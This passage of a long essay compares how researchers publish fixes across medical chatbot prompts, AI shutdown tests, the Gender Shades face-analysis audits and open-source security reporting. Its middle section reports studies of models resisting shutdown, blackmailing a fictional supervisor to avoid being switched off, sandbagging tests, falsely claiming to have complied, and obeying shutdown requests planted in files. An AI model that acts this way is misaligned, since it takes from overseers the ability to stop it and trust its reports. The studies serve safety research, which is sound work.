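| After, with the same use | 10,000 | 500 | 20% | 100 |
| After, use grows by half | 15,000 | 750 | 20% | 150 |
| After, use doubles | 20,000 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| After, use triples | 30,000 | 1,500 | 20% | 300 |
| After, use grows by half and people check less | 15,000 | 750 | 40% | 300 |

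If people check as often as before, the chatbot causes less harm than it did without the fix until use doubles, and more after that. If they also become less careful, much smaller growth in use cancels the benefit. A weaker fix also takes less growth to cancel. The warning in Omar's study cut the overall failure rate by a third, so if real errors fell by the same proportion, a 49% increase in use would cancel the gain. For the reminders that Nordqvist describes, the figure would be about 64%.

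The fix can increase harm from the chatbot and still reduce harm overall, depending partly on what the new users would otherwise have done. In the row where use triples, people ask 20,000 more questions. If those people would otherwise have phoned a nurse, and 40 of them would have acted on bad advice, the total number harmed rises from 240 to 300. If they would have searched the web instead, and 400 would have acted on bad advice, the total falls from 600 to 300.

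None of these studies measured whether a safer prompt makes people trust a chatbot more, so the growth in the example is an assumption. Patients don't see the system prompt, and they would notice a safer one only through better answers or the company's advertising. Visible warnings may matter more to them. AuntMinnie's *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams* covers a study in which Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues found that such warnings had become significantly rarer between 2022 and 2025. They worried that people would overestimate how reliable the answers were. A company that adds a safer prompt but removes its warnings to patients could produce the conditions in the table's last row.

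A researcher who publishes a prompt can't control how a company advertises it, but she can report the remaining error rate first. "Still wrong in 44 of 100 cases" gives people a better reason to keep checking than saying the prompt cut errors "nearly in half".

### Who can use a published prompt

A hospital that runs its own system can add Omar's warning in minutes. It can test the warning on its own records, keep a doctor in charge of the final decision and remove the warning if it causes trouble. The bedside system in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* shows how much control such a deployer can have. Its designers write the prompt, supply the patient's readings and tell the model to add nothing else. A separate filter rejects any text containing a number it can't trace to the prompt.

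The same designers also left out a fix they knew about. In a related system, requiring web searches had cut false statements from roughly 10% to 3% but made answers three to five times slower. Publishing a fix lets a hospital decide whether the improvement is worth drawbacks such as slower answers.

A patient using an app has far less control. She can share her medical records in a dedicated part of ChatGPT, which CBS News describes in *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*, but she can't rewrite OpenAI's instructions. She could paste Omar's line above her question if she had heard of it, but few people will do that during an asthma attack. Someone who believes he is dead won't ask a chatbot to challenge his delusions, so the people who most need the instructions in Moore's prompt are among the least likely to add them.

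For these people, a better prompt has to come from the company that runs the app. OpenAI could change ChatGPT Health for everyone at once, but it is unclear how many people were using it when Ramaswamy's study came out. Mount Sinai put daily use at about 40 million, whereas Pye (2026), in *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*, wrote that only a small group of early users had access. The larger number may include people who used ordinary ChatGPT for health questions.

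An outside researcher can still help patients with advice that requires no access to the software. Anyone can follow Mount Sinai's advice to seek care directly for chest pain or shortness of breath, regardless of which chatbot they use or its system prompt.

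## Simulated shutdown and blackmail tests, and the prompts tried against them

In the medical studies, researchers changed a prompt to see whether a chatbot would make fewer mistakes. Changing a prompt can also help explain a mistake. If an agent ignores an order to stop, it may have misjudged which of two instructions mattered more, or it may be trying to keep itself running. Clearer instructions should fix the first problem and do much less about the second, so a researcher who tries them learns something about the cause even if she never recommends them.

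### Palisade's shutdown tests

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents, reported a failure of this kind in *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, July 2025). It gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3, then the company's most capable model, interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs.

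The researchers then told each model to allow the shutdown. Three OpenAI models still interfered in some runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied once they had the instruction, while Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never interfered with or without it.

Some readers objected that the instructions conflicted, because a model that allowed the shutdown couldn't finish its maths. Palisade's team responded with four progressively clearer versions. The mildest told the model to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", and the strongest said this took priority over every other instruction. Interference became less common, but OpenAI's models often still interfered. One of them, codex-mini, prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs when told to allow it even with the task unfinished.

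The models interfered more often when the researchers moved the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, even though OpenAI trains its models to give the system prompt more weight. Deployers normally put standing rules in the system prompt, so a released fix that was tested only in the user's message could work less well for them than the published results suggested.

### DeepMind's clearer instructions

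Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda replied with a similar test in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), running Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each set of instructions. Asking for the next problem triggered the shutdown, and they counted a run as compliant only if the model asked for it immediately. If the model first tried to submit its answers early, the run counted as a failure. Palisade counted only successful interference, so its rates can't be compared with theirs.

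| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---:|
| No mention of a shutdown until just before it | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over everything else, with directions for complying | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shut down only after submitting the answers | 100% |

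The researchers found the clearer wording by reading Gemini's reasoning. Whenever Gemini failed to comply after an advance warning, it had written that it needed to finish its task or at least save its progress. It also sometimes did nothing, apparently thinking this was how to accept a shutdown. So the researchers told it that shutdown took priority and that it should keep asking for problems. Because they made both changes together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

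A strong drive to survive should have made the model resist when threatened with replacement, but compliance stayed at 100%. The same wording removed the resistance in o3 and o4-mini over 500 runs. The researchers hadn't tuned the wording on those two models, so this is better evidence than the Gemini result that the explanation holds beyond one model.

Google makes Gemini, so its researchers had an interest in a harmless explanation, but outsiders could check it because Palisade had published its code. In BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, a participant in a one-week research project found that o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 with DeepMind's. A commenter on Palisade's report tried a different prompt, which described the task as a scored exercise and gave the model points for allowing the shutdown. With that prompt,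 o3 resisted in none of 100 runs and codex-mini in one.

None of these results proves the behaviour has gone. If a model resisted 3% of the time, a researcher who ran the test 100 times would still have about a one in twenty chance of seeing no resistance. After 1,000 runs with no resistance, the researcher could rule out rates above roughly 0.3% with the same confidence, but only for the situation in the test.

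### What each side can still claim

Palisade's team later tested thirteen models. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they had no instruction to allow it. Putting such an instruction in the user's message cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the instruction added that it should shut down even if this interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction took priority over everything else.

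These figures partly support each side. Palisade can say that several leading models interfered with a shutdown after an instruction most people would find clear. One commenter on DeepMind's post compared the test to a maths quiz where you tell someone to let go of their pen if anybody tries to take it, and you wouldn't expect them to hide it. One of DeepMind's researchers answered that an escape room was a better comparison, because a dramatic announcement during trivially easy maths looks like part of a puzzle. In 89% of the cases where Gemini failed to comply despite an advance warning, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

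DeepMind can argue that the test is poor evidence of a survival drive, since a change of wording changes the results so much. It doesn't claim that models have no such drive, and it leaves room for a mild one. Palisade Research holds a similar view. In its December 2025 fundraising post, *Help keep AI under human control*, it says that training seems to produce models that "go hard" at tasks. It also says that most research of this kind proves only that a behaviour can occur, and reveals less than one would like about when and why.

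The harmless explanation, that the agent misread its priorities, is only partly reassuring because the agent still keeps working when someone has to stop it. DeepMind describes this as a risk of accidents, and the risk may persist when the instructions are explicit. In February 2026, Palisade Research reported similar resistance in an AI-controlled robot. In simulated trials, telling the model to allow shutdown made resistance less common but did not eliminate it.

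### How a fix can reveal a cause

Nanda and Rajamanoharan later advised a project that turned this approach into a general rule. In *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that if clarifying the task's priorities removes a behaviour, unclear instructions probably caused it. In a companion post, *Why Did My Model Do That?*, the team says that carefully changing the prompt and environment is by far its most effective way to diagnose behaviour. Anthropic applies a similar standard in its research. For example, if misleading names in a program explain a model's coding error, renaming them should prevent the error.

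Kroiz, Singh and colleagues applied the rule to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. They told models that any model scoring above 50% in arithmetic would be retrained to remove knowledge and would not be deployed. DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, although it could have answered nearly every question correctly. The researchers suspected that R1 had interpreted the instructions to mean that its users wanted a low score, because the instructions said they hoped to find out whether they could deploy it. After the researchers removed that sentence and rearranged the document describing the consequences, R1's rate fell to 4.2%, and o3's fell from 31.6% to zero. They concluded that confusion fully explained the sandbagging.

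The conclusion may be too strong. The researchers labelled the passage about consequences as something models should ignore in one version, and moved it to a list of past changes at the bottom of the file in the other. Both edits may have clarified what the user wanted, but they could also have made the threat easier to overlook, and a working fix supports a diagnosis only if the researcher knows what else it changed. A commenter on the companion post also disagreed "pretty strongly" with the explanation of o3's behaviour, citing more detailed experiments in which changing the consequences did affect it.

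### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment gave models access to a fictional company's emails. In the best-known scenario, as Thorstad describes it, Claude could work out that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut Claude down at five o'clock. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. *Narration-of-Thought* (Cooper and Velásquez, 2026) reports blackmail rates of up to 96% across the models Anthropic tested.

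Anthropic's researchers also put rules against such conduct in the system prompt. According to *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), this reduced blackmail but did not eliminate it. In the maths test, by contrast, clear enough instructions removed the resistance in most models. A model that still resorts to blackmail despite an explicit rule against it can't simply be unsure whether the rules allow it.

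Another of Anthropic's results makes it less likely that the model was just playing along with an obvious fiction. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the supervisor in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. If it had only been acting out a story, one would expect more blackmail in the runs it called a test. However, the researchers didn't control which runs the model called real, so the two groups may have differed in other ways too.

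Anthropic released its code, so outsiders could try their own remedies. One idea is that a model misbehaves partly because it has no acceptable way to object, so Gomez, an outside researcher, gave the model a legitimate way to escalate concerns.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried a similar remedy on milder misconduct. They gave ten models office-like tasks in which breaking a policy could get the job done. In one, a team was running out of cloud credits, and the agent could request more or take another team's without approval. Agents took such shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. When the researchers blocked the official route, shortcuts rose from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. In most of the cases they examined, the agent had tried the official route first.

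That pattern suggests that agents often break rules because they are stuck. In a small follow-up with two Gemini models, again with the official route blocked, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs, but in only 4 of 18 when they had an approved way to report the problem. The number also fell to 4 with a simple reminder of the policy, and when the prompt stated the policy's limits. The follow-up therefore doesn't show that a reporting route works better than a reminder, and in some runs the agents took the credits anyway. A deployer might still prefer the reporting route, because it lets the agent tell a person that the task is stuck.

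### A prompt for an experiment and a prompt for use

DeepMind's wording worked in every run, but the researchers didn't recommend it as a general safeguard. They thought resistance might return in a modified test. In the comments, one of them called clarifying instructions "definitely a sticking plaster, not a universal remedy" and said the purpose was to find out what drove the behaviour.

A prompt written for an experiment only has to change the suspected cause and leave everything else as it was, so it can be clumsy and work for only one model on one task. A prompt meant for deployment has to work on tasks the researcher never tried, without causing new problems. The prompts in this section mostly meet the first standard. Publishing their exact wording is still worthwhile because other researchers need it to repeat the experiments, but whoever publishes a prompt should say which standard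 it meets.

The main objection to relying on such prompts came from a commenter on DeepMind's post, who thought the wording would probably stop a model from resisting shutdown but not from, say, reporting its user to the government. Many unwanted actions can help an agent achieve a goal, and nobody can list them all in a prompt. Preventing one may leave the reasoning behind it in place and make the model look safer than it is.

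DeepMind's researcher agreed that the fix probably wouldn't generalise far, but said the experiment didn't need it to. Another participant was more hopeful about prompts, and thought much of the danger would become manageable if users could state a general limit in plain language and models reliably obeyed it. But this participant conceded that telling a model to follow its user's intent wouldn't have worked in the maths test, because the model couldn't tell what the user intended.

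The objection is a strong argument against recommending the prompt, but not against testing it. A researcher who finds that two sentences stop a model from resisting shutdown has learned something about that test, even if the model behaves differently elsewhere. But she gives deployers false assurance if she tells them that the two sentences make agents safe to switch off.

The fix could also do harm. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) hid false shutdown requests in files that agents read while working. The right response was to carry on. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 false requests. Fable 5 stopped for only one, but on similar tasks it ignored 23% of the shutdown requests that the researchers sent directly. The agents had no way to check who was asking. An instruction to put shutdown above everything else might make it easier for both operators and attackers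 to stop an agent like Fable 5.

Biyani and colleagues then gave the agents a tool for verifying who had sent a request. With it, Fable 5 complied with every genuine request on those tasks, and most of the other models improved too. A deployer has to build such a tool into the scaffold, which takes more work than pasting in a prompt. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on interrupting AI agents, argues that even a firmly worded instruction is only one of the things a model weighs, and that whether anyone can stop an agent also depends on the program that carries out its actions and on who controls that program's permissions. Developers can also try to train the resistance away, but an operator who controls the program can stop the agent without waiting for them to do so.

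### Retests on newer models

Models still sometimes resist shutdown. Biyani and colleagues inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and ran 63,000 tests across seven models. Even with the verification tool, the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The highest rate for a single model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on one set. Some agents confirmed that a request was genuine and carried on anyway. Kimi K3, for example, postponed a shutdown because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it, which fits the view that unfinished work is a large part of the problem.

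Zhang, Li and colleagues found much higher rates in a test designed to put pressure on the model. Their agents had to make decisions about themselves, such as whether to accept a shutdown, give up access to a system or report their own mistakes. Across fifteen models, the agents acted to preserve themselves in 26.4% of 6,944 runs, with rates ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures include runs in which the agent only hesitated or protested before complying, and some in which it handed the decision back to a person, so they can't be compared with the rates in the simpler shutdown tests.

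Their results suggest that Palisade's critics were right about one cause of resistance and that there is at least one other. Agents that resisted gave their own fate as the reason in 37% of cases and the task in 30%. When the researchers replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode, resistance that cited the agent's fate fell from 10% of runs to 3%, while resistance that cited the task stayed at 12%. Giving the agent less freedom over how it worked roughly halved the resistance that cited the task without changing the rest. An agent's stated reason may not be its real one, but the two kinds of resistance did respond to different changes.

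The researchers also compared runs that differed only in who would bear the consequences. Agents deliberately gave wrong answers on a short knowledge test in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their deletion, and in 5% when it would not. Unclear priorities can't easily explain that difference. The remedies also worked better for some models than for others. When agents faced restriction instead of deletion, Claude Haiku 5.5 blocked the outcome its user wanted 39 percentage points less often, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate barely changed.

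Anyone testing a fix on such agents also has to check what the agents do. In 35% of the cases where agents preserved themselves, they promised to take the required step and never did. In another 9%, they falsely claimed to have taken it. A researcher who read only the conversation could easily have counted these runs as successes for the new prompt.

Cooper and Velásquez reran the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario from Anthropic's release on four newer models to test whether a prompt that made models reason more carefully would reduce the harm. No model took the harmful action in any of the 48 runs, with or without the prompt, so the runs couldn't show whether the prompt helped. Only 24 of them involved blackmail, too few to rule out a blackmail rate of around 10%. Cooper and Velásquez suspect that the scenarios had been public long enough for developers' training to teach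 models to refuse them.

If they are right, releasing the code helped outsiders test remedies for a while and then made the test less useful. The models may have become safer in general, or they may have learned to recognise one famous scenario about an affair and a five o'clock shutdown. Researchers need unpublished scenarios to tell which happened.

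## The Gender Shades audits of face analysis, which shipped no fix

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) measured how often three commercial face-analysis services mislabelled people in 2017, and reported the error rates without supplying a fix. Outside researchers couldn't try a different prompt, as they can when a chatbot or coding agent fails, because these services only took in a photograph and returned a label. The companies also did not disclose what photographs they had used for training. All three released more accurate versions within just over six months of receiving the results.

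### What the audit measured

Joy Buolamwini began the project as a master's thesis at MIT after she struggled with face-detection software, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. Her coauthor, Timnit Gebru, worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft was one of the companies they tested. They studied gender classification, in which software guesses from a face whether someone is male or female. Face recognition is a different task that matches a face to a particular person.

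Darker-skinned women made up less than 8% of the people in two common sets of test photographs, so a classifier could fail on them and still score well. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist labelled each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as lighter and the rest as darker.

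In April and May 2017, Gender Shades tested services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii, on the portraits. Overall accuracy was 88% to 94%, but IBM's classifier misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women and only 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. That gap of 34.4 percentage points was the largest in the study. Microsoft's classifier misclassified 20.8% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men.

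Lower-quality photographs from the African parliaments could have explained some of this, so the researchers looked separately at the South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and included many darker-skinned and many lighter-skinned people. All three services again did worst on darker-skinned women.

"Gender Shades" recommended that companies report accuracy for each group and let customers adjust the threshold at which the software chooses a label. The researchers could hardly have fixed the classifiers themselves, because they had no access to the classifiers' training and their 1,270 portraits were few compared with the half a million images that, according to MIT News, IBM used for its replacement.

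### How the results reached the companies

Buolamwini and Gebru sent the paper, with company names removed, to all three companies on 19 December 2017. The *New York Times* reported the results and named the companies on 9 February 2018, and the researchers presented the results at a conference two weeks later. *Actionable Auditing*, a follow-up study (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), compared this procedure to coordinated disclosure in computer security. The companies had several weeks to respond, but they could not delay publication by being slow to fix the problem.

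IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the paper, and Buolamwini presented its updated results alongside the original ones. Microsoft took 189 days and Megvii 190. Microsoft said it had expanded its training data, started collecting more and improved the classifier, and that these changes cut errors for people with darker skin by a factor of up to 20. Fortune (2018) reported that Megvii had made no public comment by late June, but the company released its improved version at about that time.

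### The second audit

In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through the three services again and added two more companies. The table gives the difference in error rate, in percentage points, between each service's best and worst groups.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
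| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | No test | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | No test | 31.4 |

At the three named companies, the error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. It barely changed for lighter-skinned men, whose error rate was already low.

IBM reported that its new classifier misclassified 3.5% of darker-skinned women in the company's own version of the test, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident. In the first audit, the software had been least confident about darker-skinned women, so this rule could easily exclude many of the people the new classifier was supposed to help. The auditors could check IBM's claim against the same standard as before because they had kept their original method and had no fix of their own to defend.

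### Did naming the companies cause the improvement?

The comparison gives some support to the idea that public naming caused the improvements. Amazon was about as large as IBM and Microsoft and could read the same paper, but in August 2018 its gap was nearly as big as IBM's had been before the first audit. The named companies also improved most on the group the audit had highlighted.

However, nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they might have been improving just as fast from a worse starting point. The auditors added Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because it had already engaged publicly with the first audit. Kairos is therefore a poor example of a company the audit hadn't affected.

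The companies named in 2018 had also privately received measurements of products like their own, followed by press coverage, while Amazon had received neither measurements nor the same attention. The comparison therefore can't show whether a private report with the same numbers would have worked as well.

IBM's timing is another reason for doubt. The company said in a statement quoted by Quartz that it had been working on the new version "for the past nine months". That would put the start around May 2017, seven months before it received the paper. Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told MIT News that the model "isn't specifically a response to her paper", though he added that IBM had chosen to address Buolamwini's questions. Microsoft also said it had already taken steps to improve accuracy, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. These claims may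 well be true, though companies under criticism have a reason to claim a head start. Even if they are true, the audit could still have made the work more urgent or brought the release forward.

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) reports better evidence from a third test, run in October 2019 on photographs of 80 celebrities. By then, Raji and Buolamwini had publicly named Amazon, and it had released a new version. Amazon's gap in gender classification was now 0.5 percentage points, and Microsoft's was 0.25. Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered, had a gap of 19.1. Amazon's new figure isn't directly comparable with its old one because the photographs changed. But Clarifai's result shows that the new photographs weren't easy for every classifier, and Microsoft's shows that its improvement wasn't limited to portraits of parliamentarians.

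The same test suggests that the companies fixed only what the auditors had measured. When the software had to estimate a person's age to within eight years, Microsoft and Amazon both had gaps of about 29 points, compared with 11 for Clarifai. Raji and colleagues suspected that public audits encourage companies to fix the audited task and leave others alone. The age result is weaker evidence than the gender result, because some of the gap may have come from age differences between the groups. The lighter-skinned women in the photographs averaged 32 and the darker-skinned men 41.

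### When IBM supplied a remedy

In January 2019, IBM cited Buolamwini and Gebru's work when it released a dataset meant to help the whole field. The dataset contained about a million photographs from Flickr, with measurements of each face. The accompanying paper, *Diversity in Faces* (2019), describes ten ways of coding a face, including distances between points on the face and head, skin colour, and predicted age and gender. Researchers could use these to check whether a collection of faces was varied enough to train or test a fair system.

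NBC News revealed in March that IBM had not asked the photographers or the people in the pictures for permission, as Rivero (2020) recounts in *The influential project that sparked the end of IBM's facial recognition program*. The pictures were often personal. Harvey (2021), in *IBM Diversity in Faces*, analysed a sample and found "party", "family", "wedding" and "friends" among the ten most common tags.

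The health lawyer David Harlow objected to the coverage. In Harlow (2019), *IBM's Facial Recognition Database*, he argued that IBM had not "scraped" the photographs, because their owners had licensed them for reuse. IBM did use only photographs with Creative Commons licences, which let others use a work under set conditions. But Harvey points out that many of those licences required credit to the photographer, which IBM did not give. A licence also gives only the photographer's permission, not that of the people in the picture, such as guests at a wedding.

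The librarian and technologist Jessamyn West, who found 15 of her own images in the dataset, was less worried about those images than about what she called "mission creep". Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019) reports that she objected to companies treating permission for one purpose as permission for another. IBM replied that it gave access only to verified researchers and that people could opt out. According to CBS News, people had to email IBM to opt out, and the company offered no tool for checking whether they were in the dataset. Robitzki writes in *Finders Keepers* that IBM removed only four of one photographer's more than 1,000 pictures.

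Illinois residents then used a state law on biometric data to sue IBM and several companies that had obtained the dataset. The law-firm blog Inside Privacy reports that the parties agreed to end the case against IBM, while Microsoft and Amazon won theirs. The courts found that neither Microsoft nor Amazon had used the dataset to train or improve its products, and that the events had not mainly taken place in Illinois. Google settled an amended suit in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias*. The dataset seems to have led to years of litigation for Microsoft and Amazon without making their products fairer, though other researchers may have got more from it.

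IBM had far more staff and money than most outside researchers, and it was trying to solve a problem that others had documented. It still released a remedy that used people's faces without asking them. Fixes that stay inside a company may have similar problems that outsiders never see. When Microsoft described how it improved its own system, it mentioned collecting new data but didn't say whose faces it collected.

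Auditors can face the same difficulty even when they offer no fix. Raji and colleagues acknowledged that the celebrities in their test had not agreed to take part. Their source also had fewer Black celebrities than white ones, so balancing the groups made a photograph of a Black celebrity twice as likely to be included as one of a white celebrity.

### When accuracy is the wrong goal

Buolamwini and Gebru both helped write *Saving Face*, which warns that audits like theirs could help the wrong products. The paper argues that gender classification can do harm even when it is correct, because it promotes stereotypes and has no place for people who are neither male nor female. An audit that reports unequal error rates may suggest that the task is acceptable once the rates are equal. After Gender Shades, the companies had put their effort into improving gender classification.

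Some proposed laws in the United States, or the memos that accompanied them, recommended using results from Gender Shades and from government tests as conditions for approving face technology. Raji and colleagues thought an audit could justify stopping a product but could never, on its own, justify deploying one. They wanted audits to "expose blind spots rather than validate performance", and to examine how a company had gathered its data as well as what its software got wrong. Counting errors alone would not have revealed the problem with IBM's photographs, for example.

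The strength of this argument depends on what the software is for. Raji and colleagues mention transgender Uber drivers who couldn't start work because a face check locked them out of their accounts. A more accurate check would have helped those drivers immediately. In a police search, higher accuracy means fewer false matches but also makes it easier to track people who have done nothing wrong. Stanford CIS's *Facial recognition's 'dirty little secret'* quotes Woodrow Hartzog, a professor of law and computer science, describing face recognition as "incredibly oppressive the more accurate it gets."

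This objection applies to some reports as well as to fixes. Buolamwini and Gebru released no fix, but the error rates they published gave the companies a target, and meeting it made the products easier to defend. An auditor who thinks a use is unacceptable at any level of accuracy has to say so in the report, because leaving out a fix won't convey that. If the auditor thinks the use is acceptable, this objection is no reason to withhold a fix that works.

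### The companies and the evidence since then

IBM removed face detection from its public service in September 2019. In June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, it announced that it no longer researched, developed or sold face recognition. Rivero traces that decision partly to Gender Shades, though the protests clearly mattered too. The same month, Amazon paused police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until a federal law governed the technology. A more accurate classifier would not have led the companies to withdraw or restrict their products.

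Withdrawal also made auditing harder. After IBM removed the tool from its public service, outsiders could no longer test it easily, although business customers might still have been using it. Kairos put its service behind an expensive paywall after the second audit.

The problem persists in face matching, which the first two audits did not test. In 2019, the US standards agency NIST examined 189 algorithms and found that false matches could be 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that differences between groups remained in NIST's results this September. In NIST's separate tests of age estimation, the ranking of algorithms depends on the people in the photographs and the age threshold (Singal, 2026, *NIST age estimation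 results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*). Neither set of results shows whether the repairs to gender classification have lasted.

It has also become less clear what counts as a successful repair. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) reports that research by the testing company Fime and academic partners found that no single measure of fairness reliably detects demographic bias in face recognition. A developer could therefore close the gap one auditor reported and still do badly on another auditor's measure.

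## Open-source security, where maintainers ask for patches with bug reports

Anyone can read open-source code, correct it and offer the correction to the project's maintainers, who decide whether to accept it. Someone who finds a security hole can therefore often send a patch with the report, which the Gender Shades auditors couldn't have done because only the companies could change the classifiers. Many finders don't send a patch, and some maintainers resent the omission, particularly when they are unpaid and the finder is a large company.

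### Who writes the patch

Under coordinated disclosure, the vendor writes the patch and usually has 90 days before the finder publishes the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, did much to make that deadline standard. Project Zero (2019) described the deadline as an incentive for vendors and open-source projects to fix bugs faster. The team thought some urgency was justified because attackers regularly find the same bugs on their own.

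This arrangement suits a company like Microsoft, which sells its software and pays engineers who know the code. Outsiders usually can't see that code, so nobody expects them to write the patch. A volunteer project may get the same 90 days, but its maintainers have to fix the bug in their spare time.

Outsiders have occasionally patched a product without waiting for its vendor. In late December 2005, attackers began exploiting a flaw in how Windows handled WMF image files. Viewing a malicious picture on a web page could infect a computer. Microsoft planned to release its patch on 10 January 2006, but on 31 December the programmer Ilfak Guilfanov published his own, which disabled the little-used feature that the attacks exploited. The SANS Internet Storm Center, a volunteer-run service that warns of new threats, examined Guilfanov's patch and recommended it.

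People installed Guilfanov's patch because the attacks had already started and Microsoft's interim advice, to switch off a component for viewing pictures, gave only partial protection. Microsoft told customers to wait for the official update, saying it tested its own patches for compatibility with other programs and couldn't vouch for anyone else's. It released the update on 5 January, five days early. Guilfanov had limited the risk by publishing his source code and making the patch easy to uninstall, and people needed it for less than a week.

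### FFmpeg's volunteers and Google

FFmpeg is software for playing and converting video and audio. Chrome, Firefox and YouTube use it, and volunteers write almost all of it. Google has been reporting bugs to the project for more than a decade. Google (2014) described two years of fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of malformed files to see which crash it. The FFmpeg maintainer Michael Niedermayer submitted the first fix in January 2012. Each round typically caused fewer crashes than the one before, and FFmpeg became clearly more robust.

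By August 2025, the reports were arriving faster than the volunteers could comfortably handle. In *fuzzer and security issues*, a thread on FFmpeg's mailing list, Niedermayer (2025) counted 57 open issues from Google's automated fuzzing service, including 17 security vulnerabilities. He said some reports now came entirely from AI and named Google's Big Sleep, an agent that searches code for security holes. He also wrote that the constant stream of security issues was one reason FFmpeg 8.0 was late.

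Big Sleep was probably a small part of that load. The technology site PiunikaWeb (2025) reports that it had found about 20 vulnerabilities across several projects, mostly of low or medium severity, and that Google gave FFmpeg no ready-made patches. But in July, Willis (2025) had announced that Google's Project Zero would start telling the public about each flaw within about a week of reporting it, without giving technical details. Willis wanted to shorten the delay between a supplier's fix and its arrival in the products people use, but the policy also meant that FFmpeg's volunteers had to work to a publicly known deadline.

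The dispute broke out in late October over a bug in FFmpeg's code for a video format from Rebel Assault II, a 1995 game. *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"* (Rudra, 2025) reported that the bug affected only the first 10 to 20 frames. The volunteers fixed it but called Google's report "CVE slop", after the standard catalogue of known vulnerabilities. On X, they asked whether it was fair for trillion-dollar corporations to run AI on "people's hobby code" and then expect volunteers to fix what it found. Slashdot's *FFmpeg To Google* summarised their demand as "Fund Us or Stop Sending Bugs". It also reported that the maintainer of libxml2, another widely used library, had resigned over unpaid work on security reports.

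Google's defenders could point out that the bug was real. An attacker only needs a victim whose software will open a malicious file in that format, even if the victim doesn't own the game. TechSpot's *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting* covers the reply from Dan Lorenc, who runs the security company Chainguard. He argued that publishing open-source code contributes to a digital commons, and that finding and publishing its flaws does too. On this view, someone who sends a valid report has already contributed, and asking them for a patch as well is asking them to contribute more.

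A patch from Google would also have taken the volunteers' time. In CrankyBear's Hacker News discussion *FFmpeg to Google*, a commenter who had received many patches for multimedia libraries said the patches still needed review and often rewriting. Reviewers have to check that a patch fixes the vulnerability and doesn't break anything else.

Reviewers also have to consider whether a patch was submitted in bad faith. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent the Linux project patches with deliberate flaws to see whether reviewers would notice. After people at the university sent more doubtful patches in 2021, a senior maintainer barred it from contributing.

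A bug report is less like a gift when it comes with a public deadline. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026), who once led security for the Go programming language, advises maintainers to treat ordinary feedback as "a present, not an obligation". Valsorda writes that security reports used to be the exception, because the finder offered scarce knowledge and kept it confidential, so maintainers owed a prompt response. FFmpeg's volunteers could ignore an ordinary bug in a thirty-year-old game, but they couldn't easily ignore one that Google was going to publish. Google also uses FFmpeg in its own products, so it benefits from the repairs it asks volunteers to make.

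### What Project Glasswing sent to maintainers

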